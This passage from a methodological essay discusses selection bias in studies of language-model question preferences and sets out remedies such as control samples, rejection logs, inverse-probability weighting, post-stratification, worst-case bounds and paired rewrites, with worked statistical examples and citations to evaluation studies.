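Researchers might be able to include dangerous questions by cutting off the answers. In the occupational experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped each response after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, to save money. The prompt didn't mention the limit, so it couldn't affect the models' choices. A study could likewise stop a model as soon as it writes A or B, although an AI company's rules may still forbid the request.

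The number of questions determines how small a bias the researchers can detect. If question scores within a type have a standard deviation of 150 Elo points, as in earlier examples, and we ignore the noise in the models' choices, the difference between the averages of two samples of n questions has a standard error of 150 × √(2/n). A difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the true bias has to be about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of a significant result.

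| Questions in each sample | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference | True bias needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47 | 93 | 133 |
| 50 | 30 | 59 | 84 |
| 100 | 21 | 42 | 59 |
| 200 | 15 | 29 | 42 |

If the bias is similar in all nine types, researchers can average over them, which divides these numbers by three. With 20 questions per sample, they could then detect an overall difference of 31 points. But most readers care about the gap between two types. To show that selection changed a gap, researchers need four samples, two for each type, and the smallest significant change is about 131 points with 20 questions per sample and 59 with 100. A control sample of 20 questions per type is therefore too small for studying these gaps.

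The published study contains only 20 selected questions per type. Even by comparing them with an enormous random sample, a reader couldn't tell a bias of less than about 66 points in one type from an unlucky draw of 20.

A second random sample, taken from the 34,405 questions that passed Gemini's filters, would show which step caused the bias. Differences between the two random samples would come from the filters, and differences between the second sample and the final questions would come from the curator.

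Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, made this kind of direct measurement in another area, the study of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it gets its answer. One test is to change a number in the middle of a calculation and see whether the final answer changes to match. Some researchers analyse only problems that the model originally solved, so Pan and Pan ran the test on every problem and compared the results. GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems but on 58.1% of those it had originally solved, so selection added 7.4 percentage points. The other three models that made mistakes showed gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points in the same direction, though two of those gaps could be due to chance.

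Pan and Pan recommend reporting both figures where possible, and a preference study could do the same. Neither figure would describe chatbot requests, because both sets of questions come from Quora.

### Recording every rejection

A log of rejected questions takes much less work than a control sample if researchers start it before they begin selecting. It should contain every question that a filter or curator screened, the decision, and the reason for it.

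Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, kept such a record for CAB, a benchmark that tests whether models treat people differently because of their sex, race or religion. A language model wrote the questions, and software removed those that were almost identical. The researchers then read the remaining 694 and gave each rejected question a code:

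| Reason for rejection | Sex | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too similar to another question | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Too specific | 31 | 9 | 18 |
| Low quality or poorly phrased | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Flagged for discussion, then dropped | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Grammatical errors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty last sentence | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total rejected** | 128 | 79 | 97 |
| **Total accepted** | 127 | 129 | 134 |

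The rejection codes give more detail than a single total would. Nearly two-thirds of the rejected questions were too similar to others, and only five had grammatical errors. The researchers rejected 12% of the questions about sex as "too specific", a code that resembles the Quora curator's rule against niche subjects, but only 4% of those about race. The questions about sex may have been more specific, or the researchers may have judged them more strictly. The counts aren't enough to tell which, but anyone with the rejected questions could check.

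CAB's codes also have weaknesses. Each question gets only one code, so a question that was both clumsy and too specific is counted under only one of those problems. CAB gives no reason for dropping 23 questions that the researchers had flagged for discussion.

Even simple counts are useful if they cover every filtering step. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for the programs that score AI answers during training, started with 5,551 prompts. It removed 1,276 for containing persona instructions or non-English text, 712 as exact duplicates and 192 as near-duplicates, which leaves exactly the 3,371 it reports. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in casual conversations with AI, started with about 3.2 million WildChat conversations. Removing duplicates and other languages left 1,442,077, and a model judged 560,969 of those to be casual. Further model-based filters cut these to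 1,047, so readers can see that models did almost all of the selecting.

In a study like the Quora one, the log should also separate questions the curator rejected from those the curator skipped because their type was already full. If both count as rejections, the curator will seem to have disliked the most common types.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Researchers can use a log to estimate each question's inclusion probability. They label both accepted and rejected questions for features such as clarity, then calculate how often questions with each combination of features got in. Inverse-probability weighting uses these estimates to give more weight to the kinds of question that were less likely to be included:

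weighted average = Σ(Yi/πi) / Σ(1/πi)

Here Yi is the result for question i, such as how often a model picks it, and πi is the question's inclusion probability.

In the first example of selection bias, a filter kept 90% of the clear questions and 50% of the unclear ones, which raised the average from 60% to 62.9%. Weighting each kept clear question by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each kept unclear one by 1/0.5, or 2, corrects this. The 450 clear questions and the 250 unclear ones then count as 500 each, and the weighted average is back to 60%.

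The method becomes unreliable when some probabilities are very small, as *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes about the standard version of these weights. Suppose the filter keeps only 2% of the unclear questions, and researchers test 20 questions that pass. About 64% of the time, none of the 20 will be unclear. If one is, it has a weight of 50 while the 19 clear ones have a combined weight of 21, so that one question determines 70% of the result.

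If the filter rejects every question of some type, weighting can't help, because the sample has no questions of that type to weight. Survey researchers have the same problem with people who never answer surveys, whom *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) calls "hardcore nonrespondents". In *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that a similar problem in medical studies can make the original quantity impossible to estimate, and that researchers can switch to a population their data do cover. For the Quora study, that might mean limiting the conclusions to questions that Gemini classifies as answerable.

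Every question that Gemini flagged as trash had an inclusion probability of zero. Researchers could still try giving more weight to the unclear questions that passed the filter, but they would have to assume that these resemble the unclear questions Gemini discarded. That assumption is doubtful, because Gemini presumably discarded the worst ones.

Pan and Pan could test an assumption like this because they had results for every problem. The problems that GLM-5.3 solved tended to have fewer steps, so Pan and Pan reweighted the solved problems by number of steps. This was a sensible feature to choose, but the reweighting removed only 23% to 34% of the 7.4-point gap, so most of the gap came from something else.

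A better approach is to prevent zero selection probabilities by randomly keeping 5% of the questions the filter would otherwise reject. In the Quora study, this would have kept about 280 of the 5,595 discarded questions, each with a weight of 20. After a safety check, these would have served as a small control sample for the filters.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification corrects the shares of each question type. Researchers calculate the average result for each type, multiply it by that type's share of the target population, and add up the products:

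population average = W1·Ȳ1 + W2·Ȳ2 + … + W9·Ȳ9

W is a type's share and Ȳ is its average. Once researchers know the shares, they don't have to run any new trials.

In the earlier example of a pool with nine types, weighting by their shares moves the average score from 0 to +105.

Reweighting makes the average less precise because a few questions count for much more than the others. The 20 questions of the most common type determine 40% of the result, while the 20 of the rarest determine 3%. If scores within each type have a standard deviation of 150, the variance of the weighted average is 150²/20 times the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.03² + 0.03², or 0.2284. The average of n questions drawn in proportion to the shares has a variance of 150²/n, which is the same when n is 20/0.2284, or about 88, the figure given earlier. Statisticians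 call this the effective sample size of the 180 balanced questions. The standard error is 16 points, compared with 11 for 180 questions in natural proportions.

Researchers already use this method to evaluate models. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had language models rewrite test questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people. They discarded rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. Discarding these could have changed the mix of easy and hard questions, so they sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and restored each group's original share.

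*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to old results. The researchers fixed errors in a set of puzzles, then reweighted the old scores for each puzzle family to match the new mix, without rerunning the old models. They call the comparison approximate because the puzzles and the programs that check the answers had also changed.

The choice of shares can matter a lot. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives the example of a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. Similarly, a balanced average can correctly describe a list of question types and still be a poor guide to what a deployed model spends its time on.

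Post-stratification doesn't correct for filtering within a type. If Gemini and the curator removed every unclear relationship question, changing the weight of the clear ones doesn't restore the unclear ones. Researchers could reweight by type and clarity together, but they would need some unclear questions of every type and a reliable way to label them. The 20 models agreed less about ambiguity than about any other feature, so corrections based on different models' labels could differ a lot.

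### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can calculate how far off a result could be without further testing or labelling. Suppose filters removed 14% of the questions of one type, and a model picks the remaining ones over a fixed rival in 70% of trials. The remaining questions contribute 0.86 × 70%, or about 60 percentage points, to the overall rate. The rate before filtering would be about 60% if the model never picked the removed questions and 74% if it always picked them, so the true rate is within that range, apart from sampling error. In Elo terms, the type's lead over the rival was between about 70 and 180 points.

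The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of analysis, called partial identification. In general, the distance between the two bounds equals the share of missing data, here 14 percentage points. A larger sample won't narrow that distance because, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains, it will have missing data too.

The bounds are wider if the rival also comes from a filtered type. When filters remove 14% of each type, 74% of the possible pairs remain (0.86 × 0.86). If the win rate among those is 70%, the overall win rate could be anywhere from 52% to 78%.

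These bounds also leave out the manual stage. If the curator rejected half of the questions that passed the filters, only 43% of the original questions of that type passed both stages. Even with a fixed rival, the bounds would be 30% and 87%, so researchers couldn't tell whether the model picks the type more than half the time. To rule out a rate below 50%, they would need to know that the curator accepted at least 83% of the questions that passed the filters. Wang and colleagues don't report the curator's acceptance rate, or Gemini's removal rate for each type, so readers can't calculate the bounds for any of the nine types.

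The worst case is also unrealistic, since no model would pick every garbled question or reject every one. Researchers can narrow the range with a modest assumption, such as that the model would pick the questions removed by the filters between 30% and 70% of the time. The overall rate in the first example is then between 64% and 70%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues for weak assumptions because more people can agree on them, even though the answer is less exact. Many researchers prefer to report a single number, which can tempt them to rely on assumptions they can't defend. Manski calls this temptation "the lure of incredible certitude".

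### More than one filter and more than one curator

Running a second filter from another company shows which questions passed only because of the choice of filter. This takes just one short request per question.

Truong and colleagues used two models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, to check whether rewritten questions still contained the necessary information. The models agreed in about 85% of cases. For the other 15%, the researchers recalculated their results with different fractions of the disputed questions included and used the variation as error bars. Adding disputed questions lowered measured performance about 88% of the time, so leaving them out may have understated the effect of writing style.

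A preference study could do the same. Suppose two filters each discard 14% of the questions, with 9% discarded by both. The strictest pool contains only the questions that pass both filters, which is 81% of the corpus. The most lenient contains those that pass at least one, which is 91%. If relationship advice ranks last in both pools, the choice between these two filters doesn't affect that finding. Adding more questions doesn't make up for using a single filter. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), it likewise doesn't reduce the error from having a language model judge the answers.

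Keeping the filter model out of the experiment also helps. Staab and colleagues developed their questions with models that they didn't include in the final evaluation. Some of the evaluated models came from the same companies as the development models, but their rates of biased answers didn't differ significantly between questions developed with their own family and questions developed with others. This is some evidence that family effects are small, although the study measured bias in answers, not preferences.

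Filters that agree can still be wrong because they may share a bias, which only a control sample would reveal. All six models in the study of Japanese learners' emails gave the learners lower marks for fluency, so six filters built from those models might discard many of the same questions from non-native speakers.

For manual curation, at least two people should judge the same questions separately, without knowing what the study might find. Hiding the question types would also help, so that the curators can't apply different standards to troubleshooting and relationship advice. Software can track which types have enough questions.

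The researchers should then report how often the curators agreed, corrected for chance. If both curators accept 90% of questions at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement rate of 90% is therefore only 8 percentage points above chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

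Agreement between the two curators matters only if it affects the results, so the best test is to have each curator pick a separate set of 20 questions per type and run the experiment on both sets. This also doubles the number of questions.

### Treating questions as random effects

A random-effects model treats the questions in a study as a sample from a larger population, which avoids the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. For a preference study, the simplest version is

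Ri = μ + ui

where Ri is the score of question i, μ is the average for its type, and ui is the question's own deviation from that average. The model estimates how much the deviations vary and includes this variation in the error bars for μ.

*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends a method like this for tests of AI capabilities. The method distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. When researchers applied it to 22 models and three benchmarks, the error bars were wider for accuracy on the larger set, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends the idea to the wording of the prompt. A preference study could test several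 versions of "pick the one you'd prefer to answer".

The method also shows whether adding questions or repeating comparisons would reduce the error more. In the earlier example, the gap between two types had a standard error of about 51 points, with 47 from the choice of questions and 20 from noise in the model's choices. Repeating every comparison four times would halve the noise but reduce the total only to 48. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the total to 36 and take half as many trials as the fourfold repetition.

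Random effects don't correct selection bias, because the "wider universe" still contains only questions that would have passed the filter and the curator.

### Rewriting the same question

All the remedies so far compare different questions, which can differ in ways besides clarity. To isolate the effect of clarity, researchers can write a clear and an unclear version of the same question and pair each with the same set of other questions. If a model picks "Why does my laptop shut down when I unplug it?" more often than "laptop off when no plug why", the subject can't explain the difference.

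The method is also precise, because each question's appeal cancels out when its two versions are compared. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 150 points, and the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 60. The smallest average effect researchers could detect would be 17 points with 50 pairs, compared with 59 points with 50 clear and 50 unclear questions on different subjects.

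Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, did something similar with real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots. They had a language model translate each request into English at various levels of fluency, producing 190,911 versions. They then gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 models. They scored fluency on five dimensions, such as vocabulary and organisation, each with four levels. For the dimensions they kept in the analysis, a one-level improvement raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They measured answer quality rather than the models' preferences, but a preference study could use the same kind of material.

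Rewriting can change a question's meaning, so human readers checked a random sample of 100 rewritten questions. They gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. Rewriting itself could also affect the results, especially if models favor text written by other models. Truong and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite every question in standard American English as well, so that they could compare two rewritten versions instead of a rewritten question and an original.

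Once researchers know how many points clarity is worth, they can estimate the bias caused by filtering by multiplying that number by the rise in the share of clear questions. They need a random sample to measure the share before filtering. The estimate also covers only the kind of clarity that rewriting can change. For example, "Should I leave him?" is hard to answer because facts are missing, and a rewriter could make it clear only by inventing them.

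### What a study should report

General guidance for AI tests is still taking shape. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for public comments on a draft set of practices. Wang and colleagues already publish more than many researchers do, including their filter prompt and the total number of questions it removed. A preference study that selects its questions should report:

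- the target population, and how the corpus differs from it
- how many questions of each type remained after every step, including any step that took only part of the corpus
- the model and prompt behind each filter, with its verdict and reason for every question
- how many questions the curators read and rejected, for what reasons, how often they agreed, and what they knew about the study's aims
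- the rejected questions, except those too dangerous to publish
- results for a random control sample next to the results for the selected questions
- the shares used for any overall average, and error bars that allow for a different choice of questions
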